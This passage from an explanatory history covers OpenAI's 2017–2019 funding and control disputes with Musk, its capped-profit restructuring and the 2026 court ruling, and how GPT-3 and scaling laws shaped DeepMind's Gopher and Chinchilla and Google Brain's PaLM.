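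The sums soon became much larger. Sutskever explained why in a June 2017 update to Musk, which OpenAI published in 2024. Until recently, he wrote, a large cluster had let a company run many experiments at once but not make any single experiment much bigger. Running more experiments was not a great advantage, so a university lab could compete with Google. Then several groups worked out how to use hundreds of chips for one experiment. Sutskever thought that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had become ten to a hundred times larger.

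In July he also claimed that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lose track of what they were testing if an experiment takes longer, and they use a bigger model if it takes less time. The speed of a lab's computers therefore limits what it can discover in practice. He compared this to physics, where cleverness does not help if the particle accelerator is too small.

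Sutskever thought the 5,000 GPUs he wanted would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 to $6 million to run for a year. Donors could afford that, but he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year and thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Based on figures in The Decoder, Musk and the other donors gave the nonprofit roughly $135 million in all, less than 2 percent of $10 billion.

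OpenAI's experiments with Dota 2 showed that more compute helped, but how much OpenAI needed, and how soon, depended on how much Google had. In the same email, Sutskever predicted that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster each year for the next four or five years. If he was right, a lab could have waited and run the same experiment later for much less. OpenAI could not wait, because Sutskever also wanted it to have the best AI results every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He hoped to gain that advantage through exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a hardware start-up with which OpenAI was discussing a merger.

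Musk was reconsidering the nonprofit at about the same time. On 13 July Brockman told Zilis that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more. Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested that it was another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a three-stage plan: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and then a government project, which he marked "when: ??". On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

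By then the founders had agreed to take investors' money, before anyone quarrelled about control.

### Musk's demand for control

Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis their worries over a weekend in late August 2017, and she sent Musk a summary. They could accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, but not any arrangement that left one person with absolute control of AGI once it existed. They also wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start, since they thought the data centre alone would cost $100 million. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company.

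The talks went on anyway, and in early September Musk insisted on between 50 and 60 percent of the shares. According to OpenAI, he said on a call that he did not care about equity for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. He also wanted to be chief executive.

On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four members and Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, because he hoped to expand the board to twelve or sixteen people. With sixteen members, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called the smallest share he was comfortable with.

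The weak point of Musk's proposal was its rule for expanding the board, which could add a member only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. With four appointees on a board of seven, he could have blocked every addition and kept his majority indefinitely. He may not have intended to do so. He had told the others that he did not want to control the final AGI, and that a board of sensible people almost never comes down to a single vote. But his colleagues would have had to trust him to give up control later.

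Two days later, on Musk's instructions, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been about to commit themselves but realised they had made a mistake. They said they had not thought carefully enough about what control of the company would mean for the world if it succeeded, and that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email, Sutskever compared this danger with the "AGI dictatorship" they all feared Hassabis could create.

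Their evidence was Musk's conduct in the negotiation. He said he hated being a chief executive but insisted on the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. Musk had argued that his colleagues' greatest power was their freedom to leave. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual, so a threat to resign would carry little weight. The same point applies to Hassabis's faith in influence from inside, because a scientist's influence depends on the company needing him, and it may need him least when the decisions matter most.

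Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had made them avoid the question of control, while Altman had not backed down. They told Altman that they did not fully trust his judgement either. They could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

While Musk was suing OpenAI, it chose to publish emails that make him look domineering. This message also reflects badly on Altman and on its two writers, which makes it more credible than most of the others. It shows that at least two founders applied their argument against Hassabis to people on their own side, at the risk of losing their largest donor.

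Musk replied nine minutes later. He said this was the final straw and that the others should either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

Returning to the nonprofit did not solve the funding problem. On 22 September Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations with a determined effort, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman also mentioned that Holden Karnofsky, who worked in philanthropy and was on OpenAI's board in 2019, disliked the move to a for-profit and might offer more if they gave it up. Altman suggested $100 million. Even hundreds of millions would have been well short of what Sutskever thought AGI would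 need.

### "Certain failure relative to Google"

Over the winter, the founders considered raising money for OpenAI through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Members of OpenAI's safety team worried about unintended effects. Musk refused to support the idea because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility.

On 31 January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading deep learning conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded it to the other founders within the hour and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought the only ways forward were to greatly expand OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both.

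A count of conference papers is weak support for such a forecast. Karpathy had called it an imperfect measure, and Brockman said that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. Brockman preferred to judge by working systems, and counted only two major demonstrations in the previous five years, one each by DeepMind and OpenAI. He wanted to keep trying to remain a nonprofit, because the moral high ground was OpenAI's "biggest tool". But he reported that while some people were willing to donate, interest in investing was very strong.

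Karpathy made a better case for Musk's pessimism late that night. Alphabet had reported about $20 billion in profit for 2016, so it could easily afford DeepMind even if DeepMind earned nothing. He suspected that compute was necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient, and he thought the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s. He also warned that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by publishing openly.

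Karpathy did not think an ordinary for-profit company would fix this. Building a product would take time and distract from research, and investors might push in the wrong direction. He suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow". With OpenAI's help, Tesla might have a working self-driving system in two or three years, sell many more cars, and use the revenue to pay for AI research at the right scale. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever and called it exactly right. He wrote that even through Tesla, the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small but not zero.

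Musk ran Tesla and Karpathy worked there, so both had an interest in the proposal. The merger would also have put OpenAI in much the same position as DeepMind. Brockman and Sutskever had warned in September that Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' return, which was not OpenAI's mission. If OpenAI had depended on Tesla's car sales, Musk could one day have told it that AI was central to Tesla's products, as Pichai told DeepMind about Google's. According to OpenAI, the merger would have given it a $1 billion budget immediately, but its staff did not want to work at Tesla.

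Musk left OpenAI on 20 February 2018. OpenAI says that at a farewell meeting he told staff to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year. He said he would do advanced AI research at Tesla, which he believed was the only vehicle that could raise that much. That December he wrote that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%". He said it needed billions a year immediately and that even several hundred million would not be enough. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports that OpenAI published this message to show he had wanted it to raise such sums.

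OpenAI's lawyers later cited Musk's long history of bad predictions about the company. But this prediction assumed that OpenAI's resources would not change dramatically, and they did. Musk correctly judged that OpenAI needed billions of dollars, but he was wrong to think that only Tesla could provide them.

### The capped-profit company

Altman was already working on another source of money. In March 2018, a month after Musk left, Altman told Zilis that four or five large corporations might invest for profits capped at 50 times their investment. Zilis wrote that they seemed willing to do so just to get access to the technology.

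In her next update, in April, she mentions that a sharp rise in the Dota program's performance had made people inside OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. They were responding to their own results rather than to anything Google had done. Expectations of when AGI would arrive and plans to pay for it were changing together, so it is hard to tell which was influencing the other.

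In December Altman told Musk that he was arranging to move OpenAI's computing "from Google to Microsoft". Three years after proposing a lab so that someone other than Google would build AGI first, he was still running at least some of OpenAI's work on Google's machines. He thought OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even if it grew fast.

OpenAI announced the new structure on 11 March 2019. The nonprofit remained and controlled a new company, OpenAI LP, which employed most of the staff and could sell stakes to investors. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) expected to set a lower limit for later investors. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold stakes in the company, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might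 conflict.

A limit on returns of 100 times the investment would satisfy most investors, and it matters only if the company becomes enormously valuable. The founders thought OpenAI might, because they expected AGI to generate orders of magnitude more value than the company would owe its investors and staff. Nearly all of that value would then go to the nonprofit. If OpenAI became only a very successful software business, the nonprofit might receive little or nothing from this arrangement.

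Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement five days earlier. In the draft, OpenAI said competitors' spending, "the exponential growth of compute investments in the field," had made it grow faster than planned. In the published version, OpenAI instead cited its own experience, saying it had "experienced firsthand" that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computing power. It also cut an admission that it had not been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit. OpenAI thus removed the wording that made its choice look like a response to rivals, though it may have had other reasons for the change.

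Microsoft said in July 2019 that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. That October, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised", Fortune (2019) reported. For comparison, Fortune noted that United Way, a very large charity, said it raised $4.6 billion every year. United Way raises its money through a huge appeal for causes that donors already understand, whereas OpenAI was asking a few rich people to finance a technology that might never work.

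The capped-profit company lasted about six years. In a letter to employees, published when OpenAI announced its next restructuring, Altman recalled that the founders had not contemplated products, a business model or the need for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute. He added that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as if there might be one dominant AGI effort. The cap was meant to stop investors in a dominant company from collecting most of the world's new wealth. With several strong competitors, OpenAI could argue that no single company would grow that rich, and it would be reluctant to offer investors worse terms than the others did.

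In 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's stake was worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Musk had registered a public benefit corporation in 2017.

### What the trial decided

Musk asked a court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and award about $150 billion in damages. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims.

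Musk sued in 2024. The time limits for suing were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI argued that he could not claim for any harm before August 2021, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk told the court that suspecting someone might steal your car is not the same as having it stolen, and said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023.

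Musk's messages made that hard to maintain. Altman sent him the plan for the capped-profit company in March 2019, and a few days later Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the company. In October 2022, after learning that OpenAI was worth $20 billion, Musk texted Altman that this was "a bait and switch". Altman replied that OpenAI had seen no other way to raise the capital it needed and still give AGI to humanity, and that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

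Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that the judge said she was dismissing the claims "as untimely". Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. SFist reports that the court still had to deal with a claim that OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law when they raised money.

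Daniel Hemel and John Coates, who teach law at New York University and Harvard, told the court that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had created value for the nonprofit, CBS News reports. Their testimony is a better answer to the charge that Altman and Brockman looted a charity than to the question of control, because a foundation can own valuable shares and still be unable to stop the company from doing something dangerous.

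Altman testified that Musk had "abandoned us" and jeopardised the mission, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he had lost his chance of sole control and owned a competitor. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty, citing Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who had said he told one person one thing and the next the opposite. Both attacks are relevant to the founders' original plan, which depended on people trusting whoever was in charge.

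### Compute, control and rivalry

Google's wish for control was the main reason Project Mario failed. Even if compute had been cheap enough in 2017 for DeepMind to buy its own with a fraction of the $5 billion, Pichai would still have regarded AI as central to Google's products, and Google would still have owned DeepMind. The cost of compute mattered because it had led DeepMind to join Google and made leaving expensive.

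There is little sign that OpenAI's existence decided Google's answer. In 2017 OpenAI had a few dozen staff, little hardware and nothing to sell. Rivalry probably influenced Google more generally, because a company that expects to compete on AI with Facebook, Microsoft and others has reason to keep its best researchers. That motive would be as much ordinary commercial need as competition over AGI. The evidence is also thinner than for OpenAI, because Mallaby relied heavily on interviews with Hassabis, while the messages between OpenAI's founders date from the weeks when they were arguing.

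The cost of compute drove OpenAI to abandon its nonprofit model. Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed to leave that model by the summer of 2017, before they argued about shares and board seats, and the remaining founders reached the same conclusion after Musk left. Musk's wish for control explains why he left, and perhaps why OpenAI spent another year and a half looking for a structure, but it does not explain why OpenAI could not continue as a nonprofit. If he had accepted a quarter of the votes from the start, OpenAI would still have become a company with investors, and sooner.

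Rivalry with Google affected OpenAI's plans more than DeepMind's, because it determined how quickly OpenAI needed money. Sutskever believed that AGI required very large experiments, whoever was building it. But he measured OpenAI's needs against Brain's 100,000 GPUs, and Musk judged every proposal by whether it could make OpenAI a counterweight to Google. A nonprofit that was willing to come second, or to study the safety of other people's systems, could have relied on donations. The founders rejected that role, and in OpenAI's 2018 Charter they argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence.

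Later events at OpenAI partly support Hassabis's view that structure matters less than influence. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power that DeepMind's leaders had failed to win for their own board. In 2023 it used that power to dismiss Altman, but he was back in his job within days. Still, a lab without legal protection keeps its influence only as long as its owner allows, and in 2026 DeepMind lost some of the autonomy it had kept inside Google.

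## What did GPT-2 and GPT-3 change in research at Google Brain and DeepMind?

OpenAI stopped relying on donations so that it could run larger experiments. By 2020, its largest experiments were language models, programs that learn by predicting the next piece of a text. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion.

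DeepMind and Google Brain had far more computing power than OpenAI, and Google researchers had invented the Transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yet neither lab had built anything like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Within two years of GPT-3's release, DeepMind had published Gopher and Chinchilla, and Brain had published PaLM. There is reasonable evidence that GPT-3 made DeepMind more ambitious about language. Brain was already enlarging its models, so GPT-3's influence there is harder to establish.

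### Three research bets

Between 2017 and 2020, DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning and ideas from neuroscience. After Go, its researchers worked on the video game StarCraft and protein folding. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen called DeepMind's outlook the "weak scaling hypothesis". He judged the labs from outside, mostly by what they published. In his account, DeepMind's leaders expected to reach AGI by finding the right algorithms one at a time, roughly reproducing a mammal's brain module by module. More compute would help them find and then enlarge each module, but it could not replace the search for algorithms.

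Brain's managers mostly let researchers choose their own projects, and the Transformer came out of this approach. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI and later led Google's work on large language models, says that from 2012 to 2017 a researcher and a few friends could write a paper that changed the world this way. He thinks AI research changed in 2017 and that most labs failed to notice.

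OpenAI put more of its people and machines into fewer projects, partly because of competition with Google. When Luan arrived as roughly the thirtieth employee, part of his job was to explain how OpenAI differed from a smaller Google Brain. OpenAI needed more of an identity than being a lab for people who lived in San Francisco and didn't want to commute to Google's headquarters. He and his colleagues decided to pick a few large scientific goals and pursue them whether or not the methods were new. Gwern similarly argues that OpenAI bet on scale because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose by trying another.

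The GPT-2 paper followed this policy closely. Luan recalls that its description of the model ran about a paragraph, because the model was a standard Transformer. He and Alec Radford, the researcher behind the GPT series, expected senior people in the field to hate the paper for its lack of novelty.

GPT-2 also helped OpenAI fund GPT-3. Luan demonstrated a slightly larger version of GPT-2 to Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, at the last meeting before Microsoft invested in 2019. Scott had already warned Nadella that Microsoft was far behind Google and DeepMind, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese article on DeepMind's history. Microsoft thus funded OpenAI's larger models partly because it was afraid of Google.

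### Could a program learn about the world from text?

Before the Transformer, most language networks processed a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a running summary, which tended to lose information about earlier words. In a step called attention, a Transformer calculates how relevant each word in a passage is to every other word and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. During training, the network can do this for all the words at once, so engineers can spread the work over many chips. Google researchers published the design in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. In OpenAI's GPT models, attention covers only the words so far, and the network predicts what comes next.

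Hassabis doubted that a language model could become generally intelligent. Rosa Del Mar (2026) summarises Mallaby as saying that Hassabis thought language models lacked grounding, meaning nothing tied their words to perception or action. A program trained on text about cups, but which had never seen or lifted one, might produce correct sentences about cups without knowing what they are. DeepMind's work on games fitted this view, because an agent in a game acts and sees the consequences. According to Mallaby's biography, Hassabis and his colleagues also looked down on OpenAI's work as brute-force engineering that lacked intelligence.

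Sutskever, by contrast, held that compression is intelligence, as Huxiu puts it, and that a model that predicts the next word accurately must understand the world the words describe. OpenAI's large Dota project ran until 2019, so Huxiu oversimplifies when it says that Sutskever recognised the Transformer's value at once and stopped OpenAI's existing lines of work to pursue it.

Gwern explains the reasoning behind Sutskever's view by imagining a program that guesses a text one character at a time. If it guesses at random, it needs about 8 bits of extra information to get each character right. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to around 5 bits, learning which words exist to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to fewer than 3. At about 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. People need roughly 0.7, and closing that last gap requires knowing, for example, that ice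 cream in a freezer does not melt. Most of these numbers are only illustrations. Gwern uses them to argue that the knowledge people care about most barely changes the average score, because few characters in a text depend on it, and that a small or briefly trained model therefore never acquires it.

Gwern admits that this argument did not convince him before GPT-3. It shows that a perfect predictor would have to understand the world, but not that anyone could build a model good enough for this to matter. Such a model might need more text than exists, or have to be impossibly large. These doubts were reasonable in 2018, and Hassabis could have shared them without being arrogant.

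GPT-3 made it harder to doubt language models. OpenAI trained it only to predict text from the internet, but given a few examples in its prompt, it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic without further training, an ability called few-shot learning. According to Rosa Del Mar, GPT-3's performance forced Hassabis to reassess language models. The surprise seems to have lasted. In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby quotes one speaker who would have expected a model trained on fourteen trillion words to be "pathetic" and now calls language models "unreasonably effective".

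None of this proved that text alone is enough for AGI, and Hassabis still thinks it is not, but he could no longer treat language as a secondary area of research.

### Why Google did not scale the Transformer first

Luan blames the way Brain shared out its chips. Under a system called the Brain Credit Marketplace, researchers received credits and spent them on computing time at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work. Luan thinks Google should have given half of its TPUs, its own AI chips, to Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors. Shazeer had been talking about trillion-parameter models since 2017. If Google had backed him, Luan says, "I think they would have destroyed us."

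While training GPT-3, OpenAI's staff were hurrying to beat a Google project that had never properly started. Luan did not know this at the time. He woke up stressed every day, assuming that Shazeer was doing the same research with more compute and would finish first.

Gwern wrote in 2020 that Google's labs had the hardware, budgets and people but lacked a vision, because they did not share Sutskever's belief in scaling. He considered Brain too practical and too focused on the short term to spend heavily on an unproven idea.

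The two accounts are largely compatible. Luan shows that at least one senior person at Brain had the vision. Gwern's explanation then applies to the managers, who could have suspended the marketplace for one large project if they had thought it worthwhile. A market for chips suits a lab that expects progress to come from many small experiments. It also makes it hard to discover that this expectation is wrong, because nobody can get enough chips to run the experiment that would show it.

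Luan helped to lead Brain for a year, so he is a good witness to how the marketplace worked. But he arrived after OpenAI had trained GPT-3, so he is projecting what he saw back onto earlier years. He had also managed OpenAI's engineers, so an account in which OpenAI succeeded through focus rather than resources reflects well on him. Still, if Brain was using the marketplace when he arrived, GPT-3 had not immediately changed how Brain distributed compute.

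DeepMind was quite willing to concentrate people and machines on one goal, so the marketplace does not explain its case. Huxiu describes DeepMind's usual style as a high-pressure push on a priority project, and says that Hassabis raised AlphaGo's target from beating other programs to beating professional players. DeepMind also had enough compute. By Gwern's figures, training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second, sustained for a day). That was only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million. DeepMind could have afforded something similar years earlier, but chose to use the compute for Go.

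DeepMind did use the Transformer, but for protein folding rather than language. John Jumper, who led AlphaFold 2, the second version of DeepMind's protein-folding program, brought in the Transformer's attention method. Huxiu reports that AlphaFold's accuracy score in the field's main competition rose from about 60 in 2018 to 92.4, though attention cannot explain the whole gain because AlphaFold 2 was a thorough redesign. DeepMind's researchers had seen what the architecture could do, but they disagreed with OpenAI about which problem to use it on.

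Google's choice looks worse in hindsight than it was. Even Gwern, a scaling enthusiast, had suspected from earlier large models that returns were starting to shrink and might no longer justify the expense at 100 billion parameters.

### Scaling laws

OpenAI had a reason for confidence in scale that earlier believers had lacked. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers of many sizes on different amounts of text and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. The loss is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the words that actually come next.

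They found that loss falls as a power law in three quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of compute. Each law holds only while the other two quantities are not holding the model back. For the number of parameters, N, the law is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and N_c is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Each doubling therefore cuts the loss by about 5 percent, whether the model starts with ten million parameters or a billion. The exponent is 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so ten times as much compute, well spent, cuts the loss by about 11 percent.

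These gains are small and expensive, but predictable. A lab could run cheap experiments, draw a line through the results and estimate how well a model a hundred times larger would predict text. DeepMind could not make such forecasts for its own approach, because nobody can predict when a researcher will think of the next algorithm.

GPT-3 extended the trend of loss falling as compute grows. Gwern uses a formula from the GPT-3 paper, loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times as much compute, it gives 1.24. Gwern also writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have compared a figure in bits with one in nats, a larger unit. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by closer to a quarter.

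Scaling laws predict a model's loss but not its abilities. Gwern knew of nobody who had forecast what GPT-3 could do, or who could say what abilities a model with a loss of 1.24 would have. OpenAI had good evidence that a bigger model would predict text better, but it was still guessing that better prediction would lead towards AGI.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model about five and a half times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Most large models of the next two years were trained on relatively little text for their size, which DeepMind later showed was a mistake.

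### Did GPT-3 prompt Gopher?

Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3 when it appeared. One reviewer titled his response "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", and Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, recalls that view as the consensus. Opinion shifted within about six months, as people tried the model and the GPT-3 paper won an award at the field's main conference. In late October 2020, Gwern complained that no lab had yet published a comparable model even a tenth of GPT-3's size, and he doubted that DeepMind or Brain would try until it was too late.

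Gwern was wrong about DeepMind. Within weeks of his complaint, DeepMind was training Gopher, a model 60 percent larger than GPT-3. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues report that they trained it in November and December 2020, but they did not publish the results until December 2021, so outsiders who judged a lab's beliefs by its papers could be a year out of date.

Gopher was a Transformer with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). DeepMind also trained five smaller versions, the smallest with 44 million parameters, to see which abilities improved with size. The researchers tested the models on 152 tasks, and Gopher beat the best earlier language models on most of the tasks where a comparison was possible. Fortune (2021) reported that its advantage was clearest on specialised questions in subjects like science and the humanities. In logic and mathematics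 it only equalled or came close to its rivals.

Reading comprehension and fact-checking improved a great deal as the models grew, while logical and mathematical reasoning improved much less. In the argument about language, believers in scale could cite the large gains, and people who thought AGI needed further ideas could cite the smaller gains in reasoning.

The best evidence that GPT-3 influenced Gopher comes from a Huxiu article that draws on Mallaby's biography and a documentary. According to the article, DeepMind began a large language model project in 2020 with a target of 64 billion parameters. GPT-3 then came out with 175 billion, which made Hassabis and his staff much more eager to compete, and they started work on a model with 280 billion. The account is secondhand, and its writer, who works at a Chinese AI lab, describes his notes as mostly gossip. Gopher's training began about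 five months after GPT-3 was published, which is at least consistent with the account.

If the account is right, GPT-3 led DeepMind to change the size of a project it had already started. A 64-billion-parameter model would have been more than forty times larger than GPT-2, so somebody at DeepMind had taken scaling seriously before GPT-3 appeared.

The labs learned from each other by hiring as well as by reading papers. According to Huxiu's account of the biography, a researcher who left OpenAI for DeepMind in the autumn of 2019 wanted to warn Hassabis to take language models seriously. A confidentiality agreement barred him from revealing that OpenAI was working on a model ten times larger than GPT-2, but he could still share his views. He sent Hassabis "Language Is Enough", an article he had already published while at OpenAI.

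The effects of rivalry and evidence are hard to separate here because GPT-3 was both a scientific result and a competitor's success. The evidence alone would have justified a larger experiment, but DeepMind could have tested the scaling laws with a 64-billion-parameter model and instead built one much larger than GPT-3. That choice looks more like a wish to win, although a lab that wants to know whether a trend continues also has reason to train a model larger than those already tested.

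GPT-3 seems to have changed DeepMind's route to AGI more than its timeline. Gwern thought in 2020 that Legg had probably kept his forecast of AGI in about 2028. Legg had based that forecast on growth in compute, and GPT-3 roughly fit its schedule.

### Chinchilla's correction

DeepMind developed its next large model in direct response to OpenAI. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which retested Kaplan's advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed the amount of compute and tried many combinations of size and data to find the one with the lowest loss. They concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each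 should be about three times larger.

Kaplan's team had instead concluded that a model's size should grow faster than its training data. Hoffmann's team argued that this was partly because of how Kaplan's team set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Engineers usually lower the rate during training, and the model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as the data runs out. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all their runs and read off losses partway through, which made training on less data look less effective than it can be.

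A rule of thumb shows how the models differed. Training takes about six operations for every parameter and every token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The published figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days is about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, so the estimate is close.

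| Model | Lab | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.04 × 10^23 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.88 × 10^23 | 20 |
| PaLM | Google Brain | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.53 × 10^24 | 1.4 |

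Hoffmann's team intended Chinchilla to use the same amount of compute as Gopher. The rule gives slightly different totals because it leaves out some operations and the inputs are rounded. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, over 7 points more than Gopher.

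Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula that splits a model's loss into a part that no model can remove, a part due to limited size and a part due to limited data. For Gopher, the size part is about 0.05 and the data part about 0.25, so a larger model trained on the same data would have done little better. For Chinchilla, the two parts are about 0.08 and 0.16. Besiroglu and colleagues disputed the fitted constants in 2024, but by their figures limited data still added more to Gopher's loss than limited size did.

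Chinchilla is the clearest case of a rival's research shaping DeepMind's, because the paper tests and corrects OpenAI's rule. Commercial competition does not explain it well, since DeepMind had no language model on sale and publishing the correction showed OpenAI how to train better models for the same money. Professional pride may have played a part, because DeepMind had dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force and could now show that OpenAI was using its compute inefficiently. But to make the correction, DeepMind's researchers had to accept the main claim they had once resisted, that performance improves predictably with scale.

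DeepMind kept pursuing its older interests. In May 2022 it published Gato, a single Transformer that could play games, describe images, chat and control a robot arm. With Gato, DeepMind used OpenAI's preferred architecture to build the kind of general agent that Hassabis had wanted since the Atari work.

### PaLM and Brain's own path to scale

Brain had been building very large models before GPT-3, but of a different kind. In June 2020, about a month after the GPT-3 paper, Google researchers published GShard, a translation model with 600 billion parameters. They must have done most of the work before the GPT-3 paper came out. GShard was a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many parts, so it can have an enormous number of parameters without needing much compute per token. GPT-3, by contrast, uses every parameter for every token. Gwern did not count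 GShard as a rival to GPT-3 and thought Brain had built it mainly for Google Translate.

In January 2021 Shazeer and two colleagues published the Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters. Shazeer now had his trillion-parameter model, but not the kind that had worried Luan. Mixtures of experts may have appealed to Brain's researchers partly because they could build models that large without taking everyone else's chips.

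PaLM, which Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues described in April 2022, was Brain's first model larger than GPT-3 that used all its parameters for every token. It had 540 billion parameters, and they trained it on 6,144 TPUs with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. A training run that large is hard to imagine under the marketplace Luan described, so Google's managers had evidently decided by then that a single model could be worth a large share of the machines.

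PaLM beat the best earlier few-shot results on 28 of 29 English language tasks. It also did well at reasoning when the examples in its prompt showed the working as well as the answer, a method that Brain's researchers called chain-of-thought prompting. It solved 58 percent of a set of school mathematics problems this way. The previous best, 55 percent, came from a version of GPT-3 that had extra training on such problems and a second program to check its answers.

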